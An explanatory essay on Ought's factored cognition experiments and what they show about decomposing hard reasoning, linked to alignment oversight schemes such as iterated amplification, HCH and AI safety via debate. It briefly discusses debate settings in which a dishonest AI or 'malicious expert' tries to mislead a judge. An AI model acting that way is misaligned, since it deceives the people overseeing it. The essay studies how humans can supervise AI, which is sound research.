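# Ought's factored cognition experiments as evidence about decomposing hard reasoning

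## What Ought was testing and why

Factored cognition splits a complex piece of thinking into many small tasks, and each worker does one task while knowing little about the whole. Ought, a non-profit research group in San Francisco, made this its main project in 2018. Between September 2018 and the end of 2019, the group ran four experiments in which people tried to solve or judge hard problems this way. They finished some of the tasks and failed at many. The experiments bear on how far anyone can divide hard reasoning into pieces and still get a right answer.

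Andreas Stuhlmüller, previously a researcher at Stanford's Computation and Cognition lab, founded Ought. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)*, which describes a $525,000 grant, gives Ought's mission as "leverage machine learning to help people think". Ought had in mind open-ended questions, such as which policies would curb climate change or which career to choose. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that machine learning does well on tasks with a clear metric or quick feedback, and these questions have neither. Training a system to deliberate first requires a record of deliberation it can learn from. *Factored Cognition*, the project's home page, offers only one concrete way to get that record, which is to have people think by taking explicit actions in narrow contexts and write down what they do.

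### The hypothesis

Ought's hypothesis, which the group said it had worded loosely, is that people can solve complex cognitive tasks "through recursive decomposition into self-contained, interpretable sub-tasks", each easier than the original. The decomposition is recursive because a worker who finds a sub-task too hard may split it again.

Requiring sub-tasks to be self-contained is demanding. If the task is a hard physics problem, someone who has never seen the problem must be able to solve each sub-task without even knowing that physics is involved. In an ordinary laboratory or office, by contrast, everyone knows what the team is working on and constantly relies on that knowledge.

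### Why alignment researchers cared

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Much of their training relies on a person to demonstrate the right behaviour or score the system's attempts. This fails when the task is too big for the person to assess, as with economic policy or the security of a large computer network. If a hard judgement breaks into steps that a person can check, people can supervise work they couldn't assess on their own.

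Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed iterated amplification for such tasks in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). A human expert H receives a question, thinks of a useful sub-question and passes it to a model X, which answers it. H does this a fixed number of times and then composes a final answer. The researchers train X to predict the answers that H and X produce together, and the improved X assists H in the next round. At the start X is useless and H works alone. Later X's sub-answers become good enough for H to answer slightly harder questions, and X learns to answer those unaided. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes one version as continually training a model M to imitate Amp(M), which is a human answering with access to M.

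One of the paper's test problems shows what a clean decomposition looks like. Take a permutation σ of 64 items, meaning a rule that rearranges them, and ask where item x ends up after 2k applications of the rule. The answer is

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)).

One worker finds where x lands after k applications of the rule, and another starts from that item and applies the rule k more times. Neither needs to know why the question was asked. But in all five of the paper's test problems, a hand-coded algorithm did the splitting instead of a person. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their results therefore don't show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks. They only sketch a realistic example, a comparison of two transit system designs with separate questions about usefulness, cost and risk. Ought's experiments were an attempt to find out whether people can decompose such tasks.

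If the training worked perfectly, the model would stand in for an enormous tree of people. Alignment researchers call the idealised tree HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". In it, a person answers questions by delegating to copies of themselves, who can delegate in turn. In Ought's example, you have 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each. If every copy has 100 assistants of its own, the full tree holds 10,101 workers, who work about 2,500 hours in total. Nobody could staff that for one question, but iterated amplification doesn't require it, because a trained model replaces each layer before the next is added. The scheme does require that a person can do something useful in 15 minutes.

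*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a different use for small steps. Two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Suppose one debater states how many primes lie below a billion and the opponent thinks the number is wrong. The first debater must then give a count for each half of the range, and the opponent picks the half whose count is wrong. They repeat this on the disputed half, and after about thirty halvings only one number is left. The judge only has to check that the counts add up and whether that last number is prime.

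Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this. With perfect debaters, a judge who can do only a modest amount of computation can settle any problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with modest memory but possibly an astronomical number of steps. Without a debate, a judge who checks a single answer can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. Whether debate works with human judges depends on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they regard as an empirical matter. They worry, for example, about a debate of a hundred statements whose judge can take in only three at a time. Work on debate continues, for example in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a project with the Australian AI Safety Institute.

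Iterated amplification, HCH and debate can work only if human reasoning steps that one person can manage combine into an answer that person couldn't reach alone.

### People in place of machines

Ought used people to test this because the AI systems of 2018 were not capable enough. Even a year later, it got only weak results from GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of the time. Trained to break numerical estimates into parts, GPT-2 matched the human decomposition steps 15% of the time on held-out questions. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) defends using people as a variant of the "Wizard of Oz" technique from research on computer interfaces, in which a person secretly operates what looks like a machine, except that here nobody is deceived. It argues that researchers can study uncertainties about the human side of alignment before the machines are ready, and it cites Ought's project as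 work already under way. People are still an awkward substitute for AI systems. They differ in skill, make mistakes and charge by the hour, and an experiment with twenty of them is weak evidence about how a tree of ten thousand would perform.

Paul Christiano, who sat on Ought's board and gave it money, made the case for the experiments in July 2019. He argued that training at best produces something like an expert who cares only about its training objective. Alignment then resembles the everyday problem of hiring experts without being able to tell whether their work is good. The question is whether the employer can divide up the assessment, give the pieces to other experts, and reward good work on those pieces by the same method. Christiano wanted people doing this at scale before AI systems were capable enough to take part. He expected to learn enough to substantially revise or reject the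 scheme while there was still room for error.

He also thought the question was worth a small group's time even setting AI aside. It is easier to hire someone to run a conference that gets high approval ratings than one that helps participants work out how to get what they want. He was arguing as an insider, having co-written both the amplification and the debate proposals. His case is a good argument for running the experiments but gives little reason to expect any particular result.

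### Three claims inside the hypothesis

"Decomposition works" can mean at least three different claims, and evidence for one can provide no support for another.

One claim is that a decomposition exists, meaning that some tree of self-contained steps leads to the right answer. This is close to settled for anything a computer program can do. Ought (2018), in its December progress update, describes how the engineer Derek Elkins used a question-answering prototype to run the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language that can express any computation. Elkins answered the questions needed to evaluate two small expressions, and the prototype could then evaluate every other expression automatically. Small questions and answers can therefore carry out any program. This offers limited reassurance about tasks like judging a climate policy, because nobody has a program for them.

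A stronger claim is that people can find the decomposition while working under the same restrictions as everyone else in the tree. An expert who already understands a task may be able to plan the steps for strangers, but the tasks that alignment researchers worry about have no such expert, so the planning itself has to happen in small steps.

Decomposition also adds overhead, the extra work it needs compared with one person doing the whole task. How much is tolerable depends on the purpose. Christiano and colleagues accept that solving the pieces separately can be much less efficient than treating a problem as a whole. They ask only that collaboration help at all, since ten copies of a model that together do 10% better than one copy still provide something to learn from. Overhead that makes an experiment with volunteers impractical might be harmless in training. There are limits to how much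 inefficiency is acceptable, though. In their toy problems, accuracy fell slightly with each extra level of depth, because an answer at one level needs several correct answers from the level below.

A finished tree with a right answer at the top shows that a decomposition exists for that task and, if the participants devised it themselves, that people can find one. An unfinished tree shows only that the task took more effort than the budget allowed on that occasion. In its July update, Ought (2018) had planned to measure this effort more directly by having about five people work in true isolation, to show how much harder this is than having one person do the entire breakdown.

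### Producing answers and judging them

In March 2019, Ought's experiments switched from factored generation, in which participants produce an answer by decomposition, to factored evaluation, in which experts supply the answers and participants decompose the judging. Ought illustrates the difference with the trivial task of finding all the nouns in a sentence. In factored generation, a participant gets the sentence and has to return a list. In factored evaluation, the participant also gets two proposed answers, "dog" and "cat", and picks the better one.

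Ought moved from factored generation to factored evaluation for several reasons. Where experts can already produce good answers, rebuilding their work from fragments is wasteful. Checking an answer is also often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. Factored generation also needed extremely large trees for any task of interest. Ought had been trimming them with oracles, participants with full information who answer chosen sub-questions directly. If an adversary then chooses which branches to expand, looking for one where decomposition fails, the set-up is close to factored evaluation.

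The last reason was that judgments about which answer is better can serve as a reward in training a model. A demonstration shows the model what to do, but if the model can't copy it exactly, the demonstration gives no guidance on which differences are harmless.

The change also made the task easier. In factored evaluation, someone who has seen everything has already done the hard thinking, and workers who each see a small part of the problem only have to recognise it. Success would support the case for debate, but it would be much weaker evidence that such workers can produce an answer from scratch.

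### Two explanations for failure

When such an experiment fails, there are broadly two possible explanations. The execution explanation is that the people were untrained, the tools were poor, the budgets were too short or the tasks were badly chosen. The barrier explanation is that much hard reasoning cannot be split into self-contained steps without too much extra work, whoever does the steps.

At the end of 2018, Ought was confident that its participants could learn to solve their reading questions reliably with more iteration and time. It also described the work so far as exploratory and not intended to provide substantial evidence either way, and it suspected that it had not yet addressed the hard core of the problem.

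The barrier explanation is easiest to see in Ought's example of an exercise from halfway through a mathematics textbook. A reader who reaches it has worked through easier exercises and built up concepts and habits, few of which they could write down. A chain of strangers with 15 minutes each would have to replace those concepts and habits with explicit notes, and Ought had no clear idea how. Irving and colleagues have a related doubt about judgements that combine many lines of evidence, since a debate follows only one line at a time.

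The two explanations make different predictions about what should happen as conditions improve:

| Change | Execution explanation | Barrier explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants train and practise together | Success keeps rising towards what one person achieves alone | Careless errors fall, then progress stalls well short of that |
| Each question gets more total time | More trees finish, with right answers | Trees grow, and many still do not finish |
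| Tools improve | Workers quickly find the context they need | Workers still lack context that nobody could have picked out in advance |
| Trees go deeper | Harder questions come within reach | Cost and error grow faster than reach |

The execution and barrier explanations both predict that some practice should help, because beginners make avoidable mistakes. An experiment that stops while people are still improving therefore can't distinguish between them. Both are also easy to defend against contrary results. Someone who blames execution can always ask for another month of training, and someone who believes in a barrier can say that any solved task was never the hard kind. But only the barrier explanation predicts that much more capable workers, such as later language models, should still fail at the tasks where people failed, so their success would count against it.

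Ought's four experiments were:

- **September to November 2018:** programmers worked in relay on mathematical programming puzzles, ten minutes each.
- **November and December 2018:** small groups answered reading questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test, through trees of sub-questions.
- **March to October 2019:** judges who could read at most 650 characters chose between the answers of an honest and a malicious expert.
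- **Late 2019:** participants checked arguments about film reviews one step at a time. Evans (2020), in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, announced the results on 12 January 2020, by which time, according to *Automating reasoning about the future at Ought*, the group had wrapped up its factored evaluation experiments.

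## The relay programming experiment

In Ought's first experiment, programmers worked on mathematical puzzles in ten-minute turns, and each had to continue from what earlier programmers had written down. They solved four of forty puzzles. Many of the forty got less attention than one person would have needed to solve them alone, so the result is not a clear failure.

### The game

Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the amplification paper, thought of the game in 2017 while reading Christiano's work on alignment. An organiser would email a hard programming problem to one player, who had ten minutes to reply with a message for the second player. New players would continue in the same way until somebody had the answer. Shlegeris's example problem was to find the smallest cube for which exactly five rearrangements of the digits are cubes. As an illustration, 41063625 is 345 cubed, and its digits can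 be rearranged into two other cubes. He didn't know how to solve the problem, but was 75% confident that he could in five hours.

He imagined the message would carry a stack of tasks. One player might investigate approach A and summarise how promising it looked, others would do the same for approaches B and C, and a later player would read the summaries and pursue the most promising approach. If the stack ran out, the next player would write down the lessons so far and start again.

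Shlegeris expected the overhead to depend heavily on the task and the length of each turn. He thought ten-second turns would be hopeless and two-week turns fairly easy. He guessed that he could build the front end of a web application in ten-minute turns in less than twice the usual time, because the work comes in an obvious order. He thought he probably couldn't translate a complicated English sentence into idiomatic French without translation tools, however many copies of himself took part. He suggested starting with a problem of about 45 minutes.

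Ben Goldhaber built the software for Ought and ran the game from September to November 2018. Each player got ten minutes, a shared Google document for notes and a code editor in the browser. The problems came from Project Euler, a website that sets mathematical puzzles to be solved with short programs and checks the answers automatically. Ought expected most of the puzzles to take one of its players 20 to 90 minutes working alone. A player who needed most of a turn to understand the puzzle would have to rely on sub-tasks that earlier players had set up.

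The software didn't require players to set up such sub-tasks. They could read the whole puzzle and everything earlier players had left, and they could use their ten minutes as they liked. Ought chose this design to see which strategies people would come up with when it didn't impose a tree of questions and answers. The relay is therefore a loose test of factored cognition, because only time limited each player's context, and a player with enough speed and talent could solve the puzzle without decomposing it.

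### Four solved out of forty

In December 2018, Ought reported that 98 users had made 281 attempts on 40 problems, for a total of about 47 hours of work. Its fuller 2020 account gives 103 programmers and 48 hours. Both give four solved problems. At ten minutes each, 281 attempts take 46.8 hours, so the later totals probably include a few extra attempts. The difference doesn't affect anything that follows.

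The average problem received seven turns, or 70 minutes. Fifteen of the forty got four turns or fewer, or at most 40 minutes. Many of these puzzles would have taken a single competent person longer than that. Ought explained that a small number of players did much of the work and had to divide their time among forty problems. The failures behind the relay's success rate of one in ten therefore include both problems the players couldn't solve and problems that hardly anyone attempted.

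For ten of the problems, Ought compared the total relay time with an estimate of how long one person would need working alone. The solved problems took roughly 1.1 to 2.3 times the solo estimate. The unsolved problems had taken about 3.7 to 7.4 times the estimate when the players stopped. For a puzzle with a solo estimate of 35 minutes, that means 13 to 26 turns without an answer.

The players either solved a puzzle at near the speed of one person or didn't solve it at all. If working in relay had only made everything take about twice as long, they should have finished the listed failures well before they gave up.

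A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose each player spends *r* minutes of the turn working out what is going on, and then works as fast as a solo programmer for the remaining 10 − *r* minutes. The relay then takes

10 / (10 − *r*)

times as long as one person. A slowdown of 1.1 corresponds to about one minute of orientation per turn, and a slowdown of 2.3 to a little under six minutes. At seven and a half minutes the relay takes four times as long, at nine minutes it takes ten times as long, and at ten minutes it never finishes. So a moderate increase in the time needed to catch up can turn a tolerable overhead into a hopeless one. The calculation ignores bugs and differences in skill, and it treats *r* as constant when the notes usually get longer as the chain goes on. Longer notes would make things worse.

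The figures are too rough to support much more than this. Nobody timed a control group working alone, and five of the failures share the same 35-minute estimate, which looks more like a general guess than a judgement about each puzzle. The times for the failures are also minimums, since nobody knows when those chains would have finished.

The solved puzzles were also probably easier than the failed ones. In November 2026 Project Euler listed between 8,807 and 35,221 solvers for each of the four puzzles that the relay solved, and between about 1,065 and 4,485 for each of the listed failures. People have had longer to solve the older puzzles, but that can't explain all of the difference. Prize Strings, which the relay solved, came out three months after Step Numbers, which it didn't, and has almost twice as many solvers. These counts are an imperfect guide to how hard the puzzles were in 2018.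 In July 2026 Project Euler replaced its method of rating difficulty because cheating and generative AI had made the data on its fastest solvers unreliable.

Four of the chains show how differently the relays went:

| Puzzle | Turns | Outcome | Solvers on Project Euler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prize Strings | 3 | Solved | 8,807 |
| Empty Chairs | 7 | Unsolved, with significant progress on the mathematics | 1,059 |
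| A Scoop of Blancmange | 13 | Answer wrong by about 0.00000001 | 2,348 |
| Pandigital Step Numbers | 41 | Unsolved, with one bug left in the code | 4,485 |

The Blancmange chain counts as a failure because its answer had an error in the eighth decimal place and Project Euler accepts only the exact answer. As evidence about whether strangers can build on each other's reasoning, the result is much closer to a success.

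### Prize Strings

Prize Strings is about a school that rewards attendance. Each child's record is a string of letters, one per day: O for on time, L for late and A for absent. A child loses the prize by being absent three days in a row or late more than once. The question is how many 30-day records would win a prize. There are about 206 trillion possible records, so a program can't simply check them all.

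The relay players needed three turns, and each built quickly on the last player's work. Half an hour is a respectable time for this puzzle. *Skipping School with Finite State Machines* (2018) describes one person who began by counting combinations directly, repeatedly over- and under-counted, and spent much of an afternoon and evening on it. The blog post *Project Euler problem 191* gives a similar account, in which strings that break both rules get counted twice and the attempted fix runs to pages of special cases.

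With a better starting point the puzzle splits neatly. Leave lateness aside and count only the strings of O and A that never have three A's in a row. For lengths 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 there are 1, 2, 4, 7 and 13 of them, and from length 3 onwards each number is the sum of the three before it. A winning record with exactly one L consists of one such string before the L and another after it. Over four days, the L can fall in any of four places, which gives

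(1 × 7) + (2 × 4) + (4 × 2) + (7 × 1) = 30.

Adding the 13 records with no L gives 43.

Counting strings of O and A is a self-contained sub-task of the kind that factored cognition requires, because the worker doing it doesn't need to know about lateness, prizes or schools. Brumme's *Problem 191* reproduces the puzzle's statement, which gives 43 winning records out of 81 for a four-day period. A player who inherits a half-finished program can run it for the four-day case and compare the result with 43. The relay players may have solved the puzzle differently, but they could have used this check with any method.

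The relay might also have had an advantage over a solo programmer here. Someone who has spent two hours on a bad approach is reluctant to abandon it, whereas the relay had a new player every ten minutes who might see the puzzle the right way. If that is what helped, fresh starts contributed as much to the success as decomposition did, and three players building on each other's work is weaker support for Ought's hypothesis than it appears.

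### Pandigital Step Numbers

The longest chain was on Project Euler's *Step Numbers* problem, and it ended differently. The task is to count the numbers below 10⁴⁰ that are both step numbers and pandigital. In a step number, adjacent digits differ by one, as in 45656. A pandigital number contains every digit from 0 to 9.

A standard solution builds the numbers digit by digit while keeping a bitmask, a row of ten on-off switches that records which digits have appeared. When all ten switches are on, the number is pandigital. *Problem 178* (Brumme, 2017) gives a program of this kind, which uses only the bitmask, the current digit and the number of digits remaining at each step, and finds the answer in under a hundredth of a second. Project Euler rated the puzzle 55% on its difficulty scale, so it was far from the hardest on the site.

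Forty-one players worked on the problem in turn, for nearly seven hours in total. They made substantial progress and had a program that used a bitmask, but one line set the switch for the number's first digit to "False", as if that digit had not appeared. The line was still there at the end of the chain, and Ought thought it probably caused the failure. Players found it hard to locate the bug in ten minutes because of the size of the code.

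Testing the program on ten-digit numbers would probably have exposed the error. A ten-digit number that contains all ten digits must use each one once, and the only such number whose adjacent digits differ by one is 9876543210, because 0123456789 has a leading zero. The correct count is therefore 1. A program that fails to record the leading 9 would never turn on all ten switches, so it would return 0. A player who ran this test would have seen that the count was wrong and could have traced 9876543210 through the code to find the error.

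But the Step Numbers problem statement doesn't supply such a test, because it gives an example of a step number but no smaller count to compare with. A player had to think of testing the ten-digit case while also reading a long document and an unfamiliar program. Unlike the Prize Strings players, who could check each other's work with almost no effort, the Step Numbers players had to take much of it on trust.

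This case supports the execution explanation more than it first appears to, because the players lacked a habit that any programming team can adopt. It also shows a weakness of working in sequence. Each new player adds labour but starts from the same faulty line, so forty-one people don't provide forty-one independent chances of a correct program.

### What helped

The techniques players found useful mostly reduced the time the next person spent catching up. Ought recommended using part of each turn to plan the next one by simplifying the notes and restating the problem in easier terms. It also recommended tests for parts of the problem and a task list that separated good next steps from those still too vague to act on.

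Players developed some conventions on their own. In the early rounds, they began to label their notes with square brackets and strike through passages that no longer mattered, so that later players could decide what to read. When the document for a puzzle about prime triples became messy, several players devoted rounds to tidying it and writing out clear next steps.

In a comment on the 2020 account, one participant recalled how much this mattered. On some puzzles, the participant could quickly understand the problem and follow the current solution. On others, there was a ten-page document listing everything people had tried, with no clear next step. In a few cases, reading took the entire ten minutes and left no time even to rephrase the problem for the next player. This corresponds to *r* = 10 in the calculation above, where the chain makes no progress even though people are still working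 on it.

The participant made the most progress when there was a definite next step. For example, one puzzle needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which a programmer can write in ten minutes without understanding the puzzle. The participant thought such self-contained pieces helped more than tidy notes alone, but said they weren't always available. To find a bug, for instance, a player often has to understand both the problem and the code.

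This last observation is some of the better evidence from the experiment, although it comes from one person. It closely fits the Step Numbers chain. Writing a new piece of a program can be a narrow task with clearly specified inputs and outputs, but working out why the assembled program gives a wrong answer is a much broader task unless someone has already tested the pieces separately.

Goldhaber drew a related lesson about writing sub-tasks, which was to think first about what each one should return to the person who asked for it. The prime test, for example, should return yes or no. The worker then knows when the job is finished, and the next player can use the result without reading how anyone obtained it. He also wanted software that would let players hide everything the next person didn't need, whereas the Google document showed every newcomer the whole history of the puzzle.

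Players were still learning all this when the experiment ended. Goldhaber recalled that play was entirely free-form at first and that players developed shared shorthand and strategies over time. A commenter later suggested having one player in every few do nothing but organise the information. The participant replied that players had already written down this idea in at least one document. Ought has no figures on whether chains that followed such rules did better, and it said in 2018 that it had not yet learned anything substantial about which strategies were most promising.

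### Wentworth's retelling

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher whose scepticism of decomposition is based on how companies work, gives a much harsher account of the relay, which he heard from an unnamed participant. According to this participant, the shared document was mostly useless, and players spent their turns trying to catch up and kept repeating each other's work. Eventually one person, supposedly usually the same one, would ignore the document and solve the whole puzzle in a single turn.

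Some of his details are wrong. He says each turn lasted five minutes, though he isn't sure, and the actual length was ten. He also recalls hearing about an upcoming Ought experiment in the summer of 2019 and asking Christiano what the fallback plan would be when it failed, but the relay had ended by November 2018. He may have the year wrong, or he may have merged the relay with the factored evaluation experiments that Ought ran in 2019. Either way, his recollection can't count as a prediction about the relay unless the dates are corrected.

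Wentworth thought the participant's story basically matched Ought's own account. Both describe long documents and time lost reading them, and the participant who commented publicly had the same experience on some puzzles. But the two accounts differ on whether work accumulated. Ought described players building on each other's work in Prize Strings, improving a solution step by step in Empty Chairs, and making substantial progress on Step Numbers. The public participant also remembered productive turns. Both participants may well be accurate about the chains they joined, since most players saw only a few of the forty puzzles.

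The most important possibility is that one player solved a puzzle alone, which Ought's account neither confirms nor rules out. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, had suggested before anyone played that a fifth player might ignore the first four and work out the answer. This is certainly possible for some puzzles. One that was solved asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers, a standard exercise that an experienced solver would recognise and could program in a few minutes. A lone solution is less plausible for a puzzle that needs an hour's thought, unless the player had seen it before.

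The relay produced only four solutions, so "usually the same person" can describe only a few events. But if a lone solver produced even two of them, half of the relay's successes would not be evidence for decomposition. The low ratios of relay time to solo time would also be misleading, because a chain of a few wasted turns and one very productive one can still finish quickly.

### Which explanation the failures favour

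The puzzles that players dropped after a few turns support neither explanation, because failing to solve a puzzle in half an hour doesn't show that there is a barrier. Fifteen puzzles got four turns or fewer. The relay solved at least one of these, Prize Strings, and at most four, so between eleven and fourteen of the 36 failures got that few turns.

Two of the three obstacles that Ought identified fit the execution explanation well. The first is that players lacked practice. To do well as a group, they had to leave the puzzle in a better state for the next person rather than make as much progress as possible themselves, and it usually took several attempts to get a feel for this. The 98 users made 281 attempts, an average of fewer than three each. The second is that skill varied widely. Some players couldn't have solved these puzzles even with unlimited time alone, so their failures aren't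 evidence about splitting up the work.

Ought's third obstacle, inherited bugs, is harder to attribute to either explanation. Players couldn't be confident in code that strangers had written, and sometimes it did contain bugs. Tests would have removed much of this problem, which favours the execution explanation. The barrier explanation gains some support from cases in which a player needed to keep the puzzle, the method and the code in mind at once, because no convention for writing notes would let a player take in all three in ten minutes. The relay doesn't show how common those cases were.

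The long chains are the best evidence for a barrier to passing reasoning between strangers. Players spent several times the estimated solo time on them, and at least some tried to clean up the notes, yet they didn't solve the puzzles. However, these puzzles were harder, and the players had barely practised. Of two of the best-documented chains, one ended a line of code short of success and the other missed by one hundred-millionth. Chains wouldn't get that close if reasoning simply couldn't pass between strangers.

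Goldhaber later judged the relay uninformative on the larger question. In December 2018 Ought was already running relays with small, stable teams, because participants had lacked practice and distrusted strangers' code. Those games could have shown whether the long chains would begin to finish once people knew each other's habits. Ought's 2020 account includes no results from them, and by then Ought had decided not to continue with the relay.

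## Answering reading questions through trees of sub-questions

In Ought's other experiment of late 2018, participants answered reading questions through a web app called Mosaic. It showed each person one small piece of the problem at a time, whereas relay players could read everything their predecessors had left. The participants solved only a few of the questions they attempted and took many times longer than a single reader would.

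Ought held seven one-hour sessions online, about one a week, with 7 to 10 participants each. The participants came from OpenAI, MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI alignment) and similar organisations. The sessions took about 50 hours of participants' time, roughly as much as the relay, including some time spent discussing strategy. All but one session used SAT reading comprehension questions. In every session except the last, participants worked under a time limit, usually 90 seconds per piece of work.

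### How a question becomes a tree

Mosaic gives each question a workspace, a page where a user can take notes, ask sub-questions and write a reply. Each sub-question opens another workspace. In the design Ought presented in May 2018, a different person works on each sub-question and knows only what the asker passes on.

In an invented 400-word passage, Clara has inherited an orchard, and a dealer offers to buy it. Early in the passage, she hears that a neighbour sold a smaller orchard for twice what the dealer offered. Near the end, she tells the dealer that he is very generous and asks him to leave. The test question is why she refuses. The right answer is that the price is too low, and a tempting wrong answer is that she can't bear to part with the orchard.

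The question at the top of the tree, called the root, might go through Mosaic like this:

1. The root workspace contains the test question, the possible answers and a pointer to the passage. A pointer is a label for a longer text, which a worker can open or pass on unread.
2. The root also has a time budget of 12 minutes, which must cover all the work below it. The first worker spends 90 seconds writing three sub-questions and gives each a budget of three minutes. They ask what the passage says about the value of orchards, what Clara tells the dealer about his offer, and how she feels about the orchard. This leaves 90 seconds at the root.
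3. The worker who gets the question about value doesn't have time to read the whole passage. This worker spends a minute dividing it in half and gives two other people a minute each to look for prices. The workers on the other two sub-questions do the same.
4. The replies come back up the tree. A neighbour got twice as much for a smaller orchard, Clara called the dealer very generous, and she played among the trees as a child.
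5. Someone, possibly a new person, opens the root again and has the remaining 90 seconds to choose an answer.

To answer correctly, the last worker has to realise that Clara was being sarcastic, which nobody mentioned in the replies. The worker who found her remark didn't know the neighbour's price, and so had no reason to suspect sarcasm. If the first worker hadn't asked about value, the replies would have pointed to the wrong answer, even though nobody in the tree had made an obvious mistake.

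A reader often learns which details of a story matter only after seeing them together, but a worker doing multiplication knows from the rules of arithmetic which parts to ask for. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, an earlier design note, gives the example of 351 × 5019. The worker asks for 300 × 5019 and 50 × 5019, then adds the results and one more 5019 to get 1,761,669.

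Participants also have to manage the time budget. In the taxonomy's scheme, a sub-question uses up only the time its workers actually spend, and the rest goes back to the person who asked. Returned time could go toward a further question about whether Clara was sincere. But Ought's participants hadn't settled on whether to return spare time or use it all. They collected proposed norms for such choices in a shared document, but didn't consistently agree on or follow them.

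Ought had expected a human manager to assign the work, but this proved too difficult, so an automatic scheduler took over. It kept two people from working in the same workspace at once, made sure sub-questions were finished before the questions above them, and spread work evenly across the root questions.

### The cost of a tree

Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours with factored cognition. That is between 6 and 24 times as long at the extremes, or about 12 times as long if the shortest questions took one hour and the longest took two.

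Ought doesn't specify whether the one to two hours per question are clock time or total labour across participants. Eight people working on one question for an hour, for example, do eight hours of labour. The second session is compatible with either meaning. Its participants had 7 to 10 hours of labour in total for five root questions. Split evenly, that gave each question at most 1.4 to 2 hours, since discussion took some of the time. If a question needed one to two hours of labour, some would have been finished and others not. If it needed one to two hours of clock time, only the quickest could have been finished.

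Large trees are expensive because the number of workspaces multiplies at every level. If each workspace above the bottom level has *b* sub-questions and there are *d* levels below the root, the total is

1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*ᵈ.

With three sub-questions each, the tree grows as follows:

| Levels below the root | Workspaces | Labour at 90 seconds each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 6 minutes |
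| 2 | 13 | about 20 minutes |
| 3 | 40 | 1 hour |
| 4 | 121 | 3 hours |
| 5 | 364 | 9 hours |

Four levels therefore take about three hours of labour, and adding a fifth would use up nearly all the labour in a ten-person session. These figures may be too low, because someone has to return to each workspace that has sub-questions to combine the replies. The four-level tree has 40 such workspaces, so if each return takes another 90 seconds, the total rises to about four hours.

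Larger trees also give workers more chances to make a mistake, as Ought notes in its taxonomy. If each worker is right 99% of the time, mistakes are independent, and a single mistake spoils the answer, a tree of 121 workspaces gives the right answer only about 30% of the time. Real trees can do better, since a worker higher up may notice that a reply makes no sense, but checking replies also takes time.

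A session of ten people also couldn't fully isolate its participants. If ten people share 121 workspaces, each sees about twelve and can start to piece the passage together. Participants met in a chat during the sessions to discuss strategy and problems. Any knowledge they gained in these ways probably made the questions easier, so complete isolation might have hurt performance even more than Ought's figures suggest.

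### From time limits to character limits

Ought concluded that 90-second turns forced people to split up the work but also made them frantic, which might have made the questions harder than necessary. It became more optimistic about limiting how much each workspace could take in and send out, for example to 400 characters.

A 400-character limit is strict. Passages in the old paper SAT's reading and writing section were 400 to 750 words long, according to *Do Changes in SAT Reading Passage Length Change Student Performance?* (Patterson, Ulrich and colleagues, 2026). At about six characters a word, including spaces, that is 2,400 to 4,500 characters. Reading a passage once would take six to twelve workspaces, not counting the work of combining the results.

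Length matters much less for a single reader. Patterson and colleagues gave 367 high school students matched questions on shorter and longer versions of the same passages and found little overall difference in performance. A student can still relate the beginning of a longer passage to its end, whereas workers in a tree with a character limit have to write down every such connection and pass it on.

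The character limit is nevertheless a better test of Ought's hypothesis, because results under a 90-second limit also depend on how fast people read and type. Someone who runs out of time may have needed only another minute with the same information, whereas someone who fails with 400 characters and unlimited time is more likely to have needed information that those characters didn't contain.

But a character limit doesn't fully replace the time limit. Ought had explained in May that short turns keep people from doing a lot of thinking that they don't write down and that a machine therefore can't learn from. Someone with unlimited time can still reason privately at length about a short text. The amount of text restricts how far this can go, but the record might still omit the difficult part.

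### Oracles

To keep the trees small, Ought added oracles, who had unlimited budgets and full information. When it was already clear that workers could answer a sub-question by decomposition, an oracle would answer it directly. The ordinary participants could then spend their time on the sub-questions that gave more evidence about whether decomposition works.

This can save a lot of labour. In the four-level tree above, suppose that oracles answer two of every three sub-questions and participants expand only the other one. Participants then handle 5 workspaces and oracles answer 8 sub-questions, which makes 13 pieces of work instead of 121. Each further level adds only three pieces, whereas it would roughly triple the full tree.

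The saving depends on someone choosing the right branches to skip. A sub-question that looks routine to an oracle who has read the passage may be difficult for someone who hasn't. In the orchard example, finding what Clara said to the dealer looks like a simple search, so it is an obvious question to give to an oracle. But an oracle who knows the story might reply that she sarcastically called him generous. The word "sarcastically" would supply the connection that the isolated workers had missed, and the tree would succeed because the oracle had read the whole passage.

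Oracles also prevent most of the errors that the skipped branches would have introduced, so the experiment doesn't measure how much those branches would have reduced accuracy. A correct answer from a tree with oracles therefore shows that decomposition works if isolated workers could have matched the oracles' replies. Failure would be more informative, because the participants would have failed even with expert help on the rest of the problem. Ought's December 2018 update announced the oracles but gave no results from trees that used them.

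### What the overhead shows

Although reluctant to draw conclusions from the sessions, Stuhlmüller said in Ought's December update that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". He was confident that participants could learn to solve the reading questions, which counted against "surprisingly hard". But they had needed repeated attempts at this one kind of question to get that far, and he doubted that such questions tested the hardest part of factored cognition.

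His optimism is plausible, but the sessions didn't test it, because nobody gave the unfinished trees another two hours to see whether they would reach the right answers. The verdict also depends on what he expected beforehand. Ought's early design note, *Networks of Workspaces*, had already described recursive question-answering as challenging unless later workers could improve earlier replies. Someone with that experience wouldn't be surprised by slow progress.

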